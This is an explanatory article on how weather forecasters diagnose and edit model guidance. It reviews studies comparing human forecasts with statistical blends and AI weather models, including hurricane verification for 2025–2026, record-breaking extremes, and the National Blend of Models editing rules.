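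Forecasters also watch how the forecast for one storm changes between successive runs of the same model. Before the Presidents' Day snowstorm of 2003 in the eastern United States, the models kept moving the storm later and farther north over several days. Jascourt and Bua trace the drift to errors in the starting conditions, which made part of the storm system too weak and misplaced a high-level jet of wind. Such errors can persist because each run starts partly from the last one's forecast. A steady drift suggests a persistent error and which way to correct it, while forecasts that jump back and forth mainly show that the outcome is uncertain.

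Forecasters have reason to check a model's output in situations where the model has a known fault. The US models that Jascourt and Bua examined updated their snow-cover maps once a day, so the maps could lag about a day behind a thaw. In one case the model still had snow on ground where the snow had melted, and its temperatures there were about 10°F too low only six hours into the forecast. Farther south, where the model correctly had bare ground, its temperatures were good. A forecaster who knew about the fault could correct the temperatures in the first area and leave the rest alone. But such knowledge goes out of date, because each new version of a model removes some faults and adds others.

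High stakes are a reason to check even when nothing looks wrong, because an error would do more harm, though it is no more likely. Stuart and Hartfield's team expects that better guidance will probably limit forecasters' control over the numbers to high-impact events.

Serious errors can also appear without any of the other cues. One run of a US model predicted a burst of heavy rain near Omaha about a day and a half ahead, along with the small areas of high and low air pressure that accompany real thunderstorms. Forecasters could not yet check the prediction against observations, and its realistic detail was not evidence that the rain would fall. Observers later recorded no such rain there.

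All of these examples are limited as evidence for the cues because Jascourt and Bua chose them knowing how the weather turned out, and didn't count the mornings when a similar mismatch didn't matter. If a model disagrees with some balloon reading every day, a forecaster can't identify the dangerous days from the disagreement alone. Stuart and Market wrote in a 2006 article that forecasters have only a limited ability to recognise when they can best improve on a model.

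### One morning's shift

Suppose the forecaster from the earlier snowstorm starts work at 7:30 a.m., with snow expected that evening and a new forecast due at 10. She doesn't look at the guidance for the first fifteen minutes. Satellite pictures show cloud spreading from the southwest, and the thermometer in town reads 27°F. A balloon launched that morning 100 miles to the south measured 35°F about a mile up. She writes down that the snow should start around 5 p.m. and that the main question is whether the warm air will reach the town.

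Then she opens the guidance, which predicts eight inches. The latest run started at 1 a.m., so she can already compare its 7 a.m. forecast with observations. The ground temperatures agree to within a degree, but at the balloon site the model forecast 30°F a mile up, five degrees colder than the balloon measured. An aircraft that took off nearby reported 34°F at the same height, so the balloon's sensor is probably working and the model has missed the warm air.

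A second model predicts four inches. Instead of publishing the average of six, she looks up the second model's temperature at the balloon site and finds 34°F. That is closer to the observed temperature, the input that matters most, than the first model's value. The first model's ensemble ranges only from seven to nine inches, but all its members have the air too cold, so she gives their agreement little weight.

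Next she looks at the first model's earlier runs. The last four gave 11, 10, 9 and 8 inches. The steady fall fits the idea that new observations are slowly correcting the missing warmth. The pattern is weak evidence, because three changes in a row would go the same way one time in four if each were equally likely to go up or down.

She also remembers that the model is slow to remove melted snow from its map. A road camera shows bare fields south of the town after yesterday's sunshine. After confirming that post-processing hasn't already corrected for this, she raises the afternoon temperatures there by a few degrees. She doesn't change them in the hills, where the camera still shows snow.

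It is now 8:30. The guidance also covers tomorrow night's wind and temperatures for the rest of the week. The models agree on these, the recent runs have been steady, and nobody's plans depend on a degree or two, so she issues them unchanged without checking their inputs. The snow would fall during the evening rush, so she spends most of her remaining time on the warm air. At 9:15 another aircraft reports 34°F 40 miles to the south, where the model shows air well below freezing. She cuts the snowfall to four inches, adds sleet to the forecast, and records the two aircraft reports in her notes so the next forecaster can see why. If the second aircraft had found cold air and later reports had shown the warm air stalling, she would have kept the eight inches.

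### Does skipping diagnosis cost forecasters their skill?

The main argument for practicing this routine every day is that forecasters will otherwise be unable to do it when they need to. Snellman compared a forecaster who accepts guidance until a critical situation arises to an athlete who plays in important games without ever training. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist who had helped develop computer forecasting. Sawyer regretted that forecasters no longer discussed the weather map together every day, and wondered whether newer forecasters gained the same insight into how the atmosphere works.

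Charles Doswell, an American severe-storm researcher, said in a comment on the weather blog post *Chuck Doswell comments* (2011) that fewer forecasters had any idea what to do without models. He argued in his own post, *New thoughts on human machine mix* (2014), that people who develop guidance are in effect working to replace forecasters, even if they say they are supporting them. Lance Bosart, a professor of meteorology, warned in a 2003 article that forecasters who routinely rely on models and MOS in place of their own thinking risk failing badly when the weather is far from normal. Guidance is least reliable in such weather because MOS has few similar cases to learn from.

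At the 2004 forum behind Stuart and Market's article, which as many as 200 people attended, some suggested that forecasters should become managers who stay in reserve and intervene at critical moments, as airline pilots do when the aircraft mostly flies itself. Snellman's comparison with athletes applies directly to that plan. Forecasters in the Weather Service and elsewhere were also saying that producing graphics and text could take up more of their work than studying the weather, so they may get little practice in diagnosis even where nobody has told them to stop.

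Neither Doswell nor Bosart measured the loss of skill they feared. A good test would follow similar forecasters for years, some diagnosing the weather daily and others starting from guidance, and compare how well the two groups forecast rare events. Snellman's graphs can't replace this test because the models and the forecasters were changing at the same time. Forecasters might also stay in practice through exercises on difficult past storms, which could show them more unusual weather in a week than they would normally see in a season.

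Critics reply that the judgment being protected is itself unreliable. A forecaster who has formed a picture of the storm may look for observations that support it and explain away a model that doesn't. She is then biased toward her own first idea instead of the model's output. Doswell accepted part of this criticism and wrote in 2004 about the mental shortcuts forecasters use and the errors these can cause.

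An experiment on hail raises a further doubt, about how much an expert's complicated reasoning adds. Stewart, Moninger and colleagues (1989), in *Analysis of Expert Judgment in a Hail Forecasting Experiment*, gave meteorologists a limited set of information about storms and asked them to forecast hail. They compared these forecasts with those from an expert system, a program built to imitate an expert's reasoning, and from simple formulas of the form

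forecast = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …,

where each c is a cue from the storm and each w is a fixed weight. The formulas came close to the meteorologists' forecasts, closer than the expert system did, and captured most of their skill. If a weighted sum can do nearly as well, much of the time that experts spend combining familiar cues may be wasted. However, the experiment supplied the cues, and the meteorologists could not go looking for others. It therefore says little about the forecaster who finds an aircraft report that contradicts the model, since a formula can use that report only if someone has already included it. The result is a reason to let a computer combine the evidence and to spend human time looking for evidence that the computer lacks.

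Time spent on diagnosis may also fail to improve the forecast. Purcell reports that meteorologists' changes to automated forecasts at a Canadian centre for the Prairies and the Arctic seemed to fail very often. He calls that assessment purely anecdotal, and it prompted the centre to run a proper test. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an essay from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, states a belief that people add value to forecasts but acknowledges that nobody knew how much, or even how best to measure it.

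Diagnosis also takes time from other work. *Masters of Uncertainty*, Daipha's field study of a US weather office, found that forecasters had little or no slack in their shifts. In 2008, five years after the office adopted a new system for preparing forecasts, they were still struggling to keep up, and staff cuts had added to their workload. In such an office, an hour spent analysing charts is an hour not spent on warnings or talking to road crews. That favours checking the observations briefly on quiet days and for longer when a cue appears, though it gives forecasters less practice than Snellman wanted.

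In its 2026 statement about WeatherNext 3, the Met Office calls expert meteorologists "indispensable" because they interpret subtle signals in the atmosphere, settle disagreements between models, and give clear advice and warnings. The first two tasks are close to the diagnosis that Snellman wanted to preserve. The statement includes no measurements to support this claim, and the Met Office both employs the forecasters and is announcing a partnership with the AI model's developer. It also describes a central team of highly experienced meteorologists, the Expert Weather Hub, who advise on key updates to the model output. This leaves decisions about what to change to people with long practice at making them, but forecasters outside the hub may get fewer chances to learn.

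## When weather forecasters' changes beat the guidance

Forecasting offices archive both the guidance and the official forecasts, so researchers can compare each with the weather that followed. The comparison shows whether the official forecasts were more accurate than the guidance on average. It can't distinguish changes forecasters made after checking the inputs from changes they made by intuition.

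### Rain forecasts at the Weather Prediction Center

The Weather Prediction Center is the US Weather Service's national office for rainfall forecasts. Its forecasters compare several models with the latest observations, then map where they expect each amount of rain. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues, who worked at the center, scored two decades of these maps against rain gauges and radar.

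Their main measure was the threat score for an inch or more of rain in 24 hours:

threat score = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms).

Suppose a forecaster predicts at least an inch of rain over 100 grid squares, at least that much falls on 100 squares, and 40 squares are in both groups. She has 40 hits, 60 misses and 60 false alarms, so her score is 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. The formula ignores squares where she correctly predicted less than an inch, because counting them would let anyone score well in a desert by never predicting heavy rain.

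The forecasters' scores for the first day ahead were 20% to 40% higher than those of the two main US models, the NAM and the GFS. The GFS's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, and at that rate it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 level. The forecasters' lead over the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was only 5% to 15% between 2008 and 2012, but it nearly doubled over those years, perhaps because the forecasters were learning when to depart from that model.

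The forecasters' lead disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with a better automatic forecast. The Center had a program that combined many model forecasts. It gave more weight to a broad average of all the models where they disagreed, and to the few most detailed models where they agreed. It then adjusted the rain amounts to offset the models' usual errors. In 2012, the forecasters' scores for an inch of rain were not significantly different from the program's for either the first day ahead or the third.

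Many meteorologists expect human judgment to matter most in dangerous weather, so the study also looked at forecasts of three inches of rain in a day. For the first day ahead, the forecasters clearly beat the European model but again only matched the corrected ensemble. For the third day, they did no better than the best single models, and one of those models beat them in a few of the years studied.

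### Small and large changes to temperature

The Center also forecasts daily high temperatures three to seven days ahead. Its forecasters chose a weight for each model, and software combined the models using those weights. The forecasters could then edit the result at 448 places. Novak and colleagues compared the final forecasts for 2012 with MOS guidance from the GFS and sorted the cases by how far the two differed.

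When the forecasters made small changes to MOS, they reduced its average error by about 5%. They rarely changed it by more than 8°F, but when they did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15%. This is some evidence that forecasters can recognise when guidance is badly wrong.

A change in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it overshoots. If MOS predicts 60°F and the forecaster raises it to 68°F, she beats MOS only when the actual high is above 64°F. If the high is 62°F, she was right that MOS was too cold, but her error is six degrees and MOS's is two. An average gain of 15% is modest for changes this large. If MOS was typically 8°F off in these cases, the forecasters removed only about 1.2°F of the error, so many of their changes must have overshot or gone the wrong way.

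It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the forecasters' own judgment. They started from a mixture that could include the European model, while MOS used only the GFS. An 8°F difference from MOS could already have been in the mixture before anyone edited it. Novak and colleagues call for more evidence from comparisons with better guidance and from the most critical weather.

One such comparison went against the forecasters. The Center corrected each model's temperatures with a running record of its errors:

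new correction = 0.98 × old correction + 0.02 × latest error.

The program subtracts this correction from the next forecast. With daily updates, an error loses half its influence in about a month, so the correction follows the seasons but hardly reacts to one bad day. In 2012 the European ensemble mean, corrected this way, was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days five to seven. The forecasters could include the European ensemble in their mixture, so for those days they would have done better on average by using its corrected mean unchanged.

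### Later data and the choice of baseline

Forecasters issue their forecasts hours after most of the guidance they use comes out. In that time they can look at new observations and other models, which gives them an advantage unrelated to judgment. The table shows this advantage alongside the main results.

| Human forecast | Compared with | When the guidance came out | Forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|---|
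| Inch of rain, first day | NAM | 7 hours before | 20–40% better |
| Inch of rain, first day | GFS | 5 hours before | 20–40% better |
| Inch of rain, first day | European model | 3 hours before | 5–15% better |
| Inch of rain, first day | Corrected ensemble | 1 hour before | No significant difference in 2012 |
| High temperature, days 3–7 | MOS, earlier run | 8 hours before | 7–9% better |
| High temperature, days 3–7 | MOS, later run | 4 hours after | 4–5% better |
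| High temperature, days 5–7 | Corrected European ensemble | 9 hours before | Significantly worse in 2012 |

In the rain results, the forecasters' lead over the guidance is smaller when they had less extra time, so newer data could explain part of the lead. It probably doesn't explain most of it, and the quality of the guidance seems to matter more than its age. The forecasters' lead over the GFS was about as large for the third day ahead, when a few hours of extra observations should matter less. They also beat MOS guidance that came out four hours after their own temperature forecast, but lost to the corrected European ensemble despite having nine extra hours.

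In a smaller study, whether forecasters beat the guidance depended on which version of the guidance they were compared with. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, compared official forecasts for 30 US cities from July to early November 2003 with individual MOS forecasts and with a simple average of the MOS values from four models. The official temperature forecasts had an average error of 2.35°F. That is 12% smaller than the error of the weakest single MOS (2.68°F) and 8% smaller than that of the best one (2.56°F), but 3% larger than that of the simple average (2.29°F).

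Chance-of-rain forecasts were graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If it rains after a 70% forecast, that forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The official forecasts scored 0.094, the MOS average scored 0.090, and two of the four single MOS forecasts scored 0.093 each.

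Averaging several models reduces error because the models make partly different errors, which cancel. When forecasters had only single, uncorrected models, they could average and correct the output themselves, which probably explains much of their lead. In 2003 the MOS average ran slightly too cool in summer and too warm from mid-September. The official forecasts had the same biases, but smaller, which suggests that forecasters knew about them and partly corrected them. A computer can correct such biases more consistently, which leaves forecasters to correct errors specific to the day, such as the missing warm layer.

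In the 2003 study by Baars and colleagues, forecasters did not beat the guidance when the weather changed sharply. On days when the temperature had moved at least 10°F from the day before, the official forecasts' average error was 3.64°F, compared with 3.48°F for the MOS average and 3.63°F for the best single MOS. This seems to conflict with the 15% gain from forecasters' large changes to the guidance at the Weather Prediction Center, but the two studies picked their cases differently. Baars and colleagues picked days with large temperature changes, and models may predict a strong cold front perfectly well. Novak and colleagues picked cases where the forecaster had changed the guidance substantially, which singles out the days when she thought it was wrong. The differences in the 2003 study are also tiny, and it covers only four mostly warm months and reports no test of whether those differences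 could be due to chance.

The fairest test of a forecaster's changes is to compare them with the best guidance the forecaster could have issued instead at the same deadline. This guidance keeps getting harder to beat. Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, found that official forecasts and model output statistics (MOS) had both become much more skilful since the late 1960s. US forecasters now start from a corrected blend of many models, so an old result showing that forecasters beat the raw GFS gives them little reason to edit the blend.

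Novak and colleagues recommend starting from the most accurate guidance and changing it only when confidence is high. They give examples of changes that forecasters at the Center had begun to make, such as removing a model from the average when it had produced a spurious tropical storm, or correcting an error that occurs only in certain weather patterns. They also warn against generalising from their results, because they measured accuracy only for rain and high temperatures, had just two years of data on the best guidance, and did not consider the cost of forecasters or their role in helping people use a forecast.

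### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares that season's official forecasts with the models. Every six hours, the centre forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. It later checks these forecasts against a reconstruction of the storm's path.

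The report handles the timing problem better than the older studies because it scores the version of the model output that forecasters receive in time to use. Most physics-based runs finish too late for the forecast they would have helped with, so the centre gives forecasters the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength.

In the Atlantic, the official position forecasts beat the averages of several models that forecasters normally rely on. Only Google DeepMind's AI model beat the official forecasts, and only slightly, at 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts set accuracy records at most ranges, but DeepMind's model beat them at 48 to 120 hours ahead. The GFS was among the least accurate models for Atlantic positions, so using it as the baseline would have made the forecasters appear to add a great deal.

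Forecasters did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic, they beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and roughly matched DeepMind's model at other ranges. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best at every range, though some blends did slightly better at certain times. DeepMind's model was the best single model there for the first two days, but regional hurricane models did better after that.

The hardest cases are storms whose winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in a day. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models did. They also had a higher critical success index, which penalizes false alarms, so the forecasters weren't just predicting rapid strengthening more often. DeepMind's model was available only in the last of those seasons, so the forecasters mainly beat older models.

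Forecasters could have improved many of their 2025 position forecasts by copying DeepMind's, but they had little reason to do so at the time because the model was new and wasn't available for the season's first storms. Picking the best model after the season also overstates its skill, because one of a dozen or more models will come first partly by luck. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the European model was the best single model for Atlantic positions, and it was about 5% less skilful than the official forecasts at most lead times.

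A second good season makes luck a less likely explanation. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, showed DeepMind's model beating the official position forecasts in both oceans by early September 2026. Those figures are mid-season, and the official report for 2026 will probably not appear before spring 2027, since the 2025 report came out at the end of March 2026. The 2026 report will also cover few Atlantic storms, as WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) counts ten named storms there and only one hurricane.

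Trusting the AI model helped forecasters with Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that about three days before Melissa hit Jamaica, DeepMind's model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would strengthen fast. For the first time, the centre predicted Category 5, the highest, for a storm that had only just become a hurricane. But Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, told Freedman that one storm matters less than a whole season.

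A forecaster who has learned to trust a model on one quantity may be wrong to trust it on another. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model predicted hurricane positions better than its physics-based model but showed practically no skill on wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the blends its forecasters consult. The automatic baseline therefore now includes it. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next and that specialists must judge which ones suit a given storm. Figures from Cangialosi and colleagues for 2023 to 2025 show that the official forecasts change less between issues than several leading models.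 That steadiness helps people who are planning an evacuation, but accuracy scores don't measure it.

### AI models and record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from past weather, so a forecaster has a particular reason to doubt them when the weather may go beyond anything on record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in *Science Advances*. They identified the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for every land grid square and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years that most of the AI models had learned from. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce thousands of records, because each square counts separately at each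 time.

Over all days, three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) were mostly more accurate than the European Centre's high-resolution physics model. In record-breaking cases, the physics model was more accurate at almost every forecast range, with the biggest advantage in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if each forecast were loosely capped near the old extreme. The physics model had no comparable cap, because its equations don't depend on past examples of such weather.

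Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that this comparison is unfair. The AI models in the study learned to minimize their average squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 96°F under clear sky or 86°F under cloud. The AI model should forecast 91°F, while a single physics run will forecast something close to either 96°F or 86°F. If the record is 94°F, the AI forecast never exceeds it, but the physics run does half the time.

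If researchers look only at days when a record was broken, the physics run looks better than it is. They see the days when it correctly forecast 96°F but not those when it forecast 96°F and cloud kept the temperature at 86°F. This selection rewards anyone who predicts extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran further tests. In one, they used only cases where both GraphCast and the physics model had forecast a record, and the physics model still had smaller errors. In another, they counted false alarms as well as misses, and the physics model again did better.

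Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles rather than single forecasts, testing two AI systems, WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the AI ensembles, the range was 9% to 21%. In London on July 19, 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics ensemble had predicted, even 12 hours before.

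The comparison here also depends on the baseline and the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, it missed records about as rarely as the AI systems, though its Brier score for records was still worse. The researchers had two reconstructions of the 2022 weather, one with about 796,000 record cases and the other with about 623,000, and only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The AI systems did clearly better on the first, but results on the second were mixed. On readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems did better by a smaller margin, missing 50% to 52% of station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

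A later study that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the disagreement by scoring the same single forecasts in several ways. The physics model tended to win when the score covered only observed extremes, and the AI models generally won when it also covered false alarms. The AI models' main fault was failing to predict records that did happen, while the physics model's was predicting records that didn't. One of the scores that favoured AI counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it isn't neutral either. The models differed mainly in whether their forecast values were too low or too high, and much less in how well they separated record-prone days from others.

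A single AI forecast just below the record should therefore not reassure a forecaster, because it may be an average that hides a real chance of a record. She can't correct it by adding a fixed number of degrees, since the shortfall depends on how far the record will be broken, which she doesn't know. She would do better to look at the full range of both an AI ensemble and a corrected physics ensemble, and to check whether observations fit their hottest members. The evidence for AI ensembles comes from one year of heat. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold, wind, rain or hurricanes, and they don't rule out that AI models fail beyond the range of their training data. In those cases forecasters still have good reason to consult a physics model alongside the AI one.

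### What a forecaster can check in an AI model

The starting data are the easiest part to check. Most AI weather models still start from the same kind of blended map of current conditions as a physics model, and often from the same map. The forecaster in the snowstorm example could therefore compare the balloon reading with the AI model's starting temperature, as she did with the physics model. When the two models share a map, their agreement is not evidence that the map is right. AI models that take in observations directly are harder to check this way because they may have no such map to compare with the balloon reading.

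She can also check whether the forecast's quantities are consistent with each other. Strong winds should go with sharp differences in air pressure, and heavy rain needs enough moisture in the air. A physics model's equations link these quantities, but the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested have no such built-in constraints. If one of them forecasts a storm with hurricane winds but only a small drop in pressure, she has reason to distrust the output. A consistent forecast can still be wrong, whether it comes from an AI model or a physics model.

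This check works badly on a single AI forecast that represents an average. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average may show a broad, weak storm over the city, which matches neither possible outcome. The blurred detail then comes from how the model was trained and doesn't mean that today's run has failed. Inspecting the members of an AI ensemble makes more sense, since each is meant to show one possible outcome. None of these studies measured whether forecasters who look for such mismatches catch more bad forecasts.

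A forecaster can learn more from disagreement between an AI model and a physics model than from agreement among several AI models. When the AI and physics models start from the same analysis of current conditions, any difference must come from how they carry the weather forward, so the forecaster can check when their forecasts begin to diverge and which one the next observations support. Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share the same errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they studied tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same historical data.

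A forecaster can't trace an AI model's result back through the calculation. In a physics model, she can trace a low temperature to snow cover that has already melted, because the model has a value for snow cover and a formula that uses it. An AI model calculates its forecast with a very large number of learned weights, and most of the intermediate values don't correspond to anything she could measure. KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports Franklin's view that relying on AI can be unsettling for forecasters used to seeing how a physics model uses wind, pressure and humidity. He also told Freedman that DeepMind's model is in some ways "a more difficult tool to use" than the European model or the GFS, even though it had just outperformed both.

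An AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, so an office with its own copy could raise the starting temperature a mile up by five degrees, run the model again and see whether the snow turns to sleet. This would show how much the forecast depends on that temperature, but not whether the model responds to it correctly. The office would also need access to the model, and Physics World reports Zhang as saying that some of the newest ones come from large technology companies and are not publicly available.

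## The US National Blend of Models, published with few edits

For most of the United States, the official forecast for four to seven days ahead is now the output of the National Blend of Models, which forecasters change only slightly. The National Weather Service chose this approach in advance for all its offices, so forecasters no longer decide each day whether to accept the output. Whether that was a good choice depends on how accurate the output is and on whether anyone would notice its errors.

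The National Blend of Models collects forecasts from many weather models and ensembles, corrects them statistically, and combines them into one value for each place and time, with a range of probabilities around it. It runs every hour and forecasts eleven days ahead. According to the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *NBM Versions*, Congress required a blend after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The first version, in January 2016, combined three inputs to forecast temperature, wind and cloud.

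### How the editing rule changed

The Weather Service publishes its forecasts as grids, maps on which every small square has a temperature, wind speed and chance of rain. In April 2025 the forecasters' union, NWSEO (2025), announced an agreement that every local office in the contiguous states would load the blend as the starting point for the first seven days of its grids and keep the right to edit it. Offices could also continue to use local tools, for instance to forecast the snow that forms downwind of the Great Lakes. An accompanying agreement let neighbouring offices pool staff temporarily because vacancies were rising.

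A year later, local offices had a much smaller role in the forecast for days 4 to 7. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, by Manikin and Rudack, who lead work on the blend, describes the rule as of April 2026. Over the contiguous states, the blend is the gridded forecast for days 4 to 7, and only the Weather Prediction Center edits it, making minor changes in consultation with local offices. For days 0 to 3, local offices start from the blend and still make their own edits. Manikin and Rudack expected Alaska to adopt the days 4 to 7 arrangement soon and planned to pursue a similar national process for days 0 to 3. The Weather Service's notices about the blend from April, June and July 2026 announce changes to its calculations but not to the editing rule.

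It is unclear how firmly the 2025 agreement still protects local editing. Cusick (2025) reported in *NWS union lawsuit challenges contract terminations* that by September of that year the union was asking a federal court to block a presidential order cancelling its bargaining agreements.

According to Drucker's *National Weather Service Potential Staff Cuts* (2026), a blog copy of a report by The Hill, one office disclosed the new practice in a Montana forecast of April 8. The forecast included a note that urged caution and described the period beyond day 4 as having "little to no human intervention (per NWS policy)." Readers of such a note learn that nobody examined the numbers closely, but they can't tell from it which numbers to doubt.

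### The evidence on accuracy

In 2012, a corrected European ensemble beat the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters on high temperatures five to seven days ahead, which supports the rule for that range. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth presented a more direct test at the American Meteorological Society's 2017 meeting, comparing the blend with forecaster-edited grids of temperature and wind from July to October 2016. The blend's second version would have reached forecasters three hours before they issued their own grids.

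Researchers scored the blend's forecasts and the forecasters' grids against readings from 1,319 weather stations and against an analysis, which is a map of the actual weather that a program makes by spreading observations over a grid. The program waits six hours to include late readings. On temperature, the blend was about as accurate as the forecasters' grids. It looked better than their grids when scored against the analysis, while the forecasters' grids scored equally well against both standards.

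The blend had an advantage when scored against the analysis because it learns its corrections from that same map. Suppose the analysis shows a valley as two degrees colder than its thermometers do. The blend learns to forecast two degrees too cold there, and its forecast is then scored as perfect. A forecaster who correctly predicts the thermometer reading is scored as two degrees off. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka reported in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations* that the blend generally beat the official grids on this analysis, but the rough tie at the stations is better evidence.

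Even a tie favours leaving the blend alone, because editing takes time. But the test covered two ordinary quantities over four months, and it measured average error, which can be misleading. In Huntemann and colleagues' own wind results, forecasts that consistently ran too low had small average errors but did poorly on the Heidke score, which compares the share of forecasts in the right category with what chance would give. Most hours are not very windy, so a forecast that is always a little low loses accuracy mainly in the windy hours, which matter most. A reader of Mass (2018), in *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1*, made a similar point by asking for the largest errors of humans and machines instead of the averages.

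The new rule also makes the test hard to repeat. Local offices no longer produce independent grids for days 4 to 7, so the archive will hold the lightly edited blend but no separate human forecast to compare it with. The Weather Service could continue the comparison by having a few offices draft unpublished forecasts on randomly chosen days.

### Office borders, staff time and the objections

In 2018, Mass, who had helped compare official forecasts with averaged MOS, argued that forecasters should edit the blend less. He showed Weather Service graphs in which the blend's temperature forecasts were at least as good as the forecasters' for up to seven days ahead. He also compared forecasts for Denver, Seattle and Washington, DC, and found that the Weather Service was not among the top four providers in any of these cities, while the leading companies had automated nearly all their forecasts.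 This comparison covers only temperature and rain one to three days ahead. The companies may also have done better because they had better statistical correction, as Mass himself believed, so the comparison supports improving the blend as much as it supports editing it less.

Consistency is another reason for a national product. When two neighbouring offices edit separately, one may forecast 40% cloud and the other 70%, leaving a sharp line on the map at their border. A single blend removes such lines, even if it is no more accurate. Some staff had worried for years that consistency would come at the expense of local detail, a concern that UGA Extension's *Changes to the National Weather Service could affect forecasts* reported in 2016.

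Staff time is probably the strongest practical argument. In a white paper on its operations, the National Weather Service found that its forecast process duplicated some work and did not make the best use of local staff. Mass wanted forecasters to spend the saved time on the next few hours of weather, on dangerous storms and on helping communities use forecasts. One of his readers, a meteorology teacher, runs a student forecasting contest. Over five years, an average of 45% of the students beat the Weather Service's forecasts. He attributed this partly to the forecasters' many other duties, since the students could concentrate on a few places.

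In The Hill's report, Troy Kimmel, an independent meteorologist and former professor at the University of Texas, objected to the change. He said that forecasters need to check day by day how the models are performing, and worried that people with local knowledge would have no part in forecasts more than a few days ahead. One of Mass's readers worried, much as Snellman had, that forecasters who seldom made forecasts would not recognise a failing model until too late. Another cited Air France 447, the airliner that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its crew lost control.

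The reader who cited the crash also conceded that editing simple quantities such as temperature four days ahead was a poor use of time. He wanted forecasters to keep using their judgment for hurricanes, severe storms and winter weather. On that view, the present rule does little harm to a routine temperature forecast but more to a snowstorm forecast for the same day.

The plan for days 0 to 3 is harder to defend on this evidence. The forecaster in the earlier snowstorm changed her forecast because a balloon and two aircraft had measured warm air that the model lacked. An observation like that can greatly improve a forecast of tonight's snow, but it usually helps much less with the weather six days from now, because many other errors have grown by then. A rule limiting edits in the first three days would therefore restrict forecasters when they have the best information for making them.

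Forecasters may leave the blend unchanged even when they are allowed to edit it. In EWR757's forum thread *Forecasting now vs 30 years ago* (2026), an anonymous poster claimed that the office at Mount Holly, New Jersey, was still forecasting 18 to 24 inches of snow for its western area on the day a February storm began. The poster said that no more than five inches fell there and blamed reliance on the blend. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the office could have changed the figure under the rule.

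### Correcting and weighting each model

The blend's program handles a quantity differently depending on whether a good analysis of it exists. Temperature, wind speed and cloud cover have one, so the program can measure how wrong each model has recently been. It tracks the errors over a past period, generally 60 to 120 days, and gives more weight to the models that have done well. In its simplest form, the calculation is

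blend = w₁(f₁ − b₁) + w₂(f₂ − b₂) + …,

where each f is a model's forecast, b is its average recent error, and w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose one model forecasts 70°F and has been running two degrees warm, while another forecasts 66°F and has been running one degree cold. The corrected values are 68°F and 67°F. If the first model has a weight of 0.75, the blend is 67.75°F. The program works out separate weights for each quantity and forecast hour, and they change from run to run.

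A single average error is a crude correction, because a model may be accurate in light winds and far too low in strong ones. The blend therefore uses quantile mapping, which compares the whole range of a model's past forecasts with the whole range of what the analysis recorded. The formula is

corrected value = Fₐ⁻¹(Fₘ(x)),

where x is the new forecast. Fₘ(x) is the share of the model's values that are no higher than x, and Fₐ⁻¹ finds the value with the same share of the analysis at or below it. If a forecast wind is stronger than 80% of the model's usual winds, the program replaces it with a wind stronger than 80% of those in the analysis. In an example from Manikin and Rudack, this raises a wind of 11.2 metres per second to 12.47.

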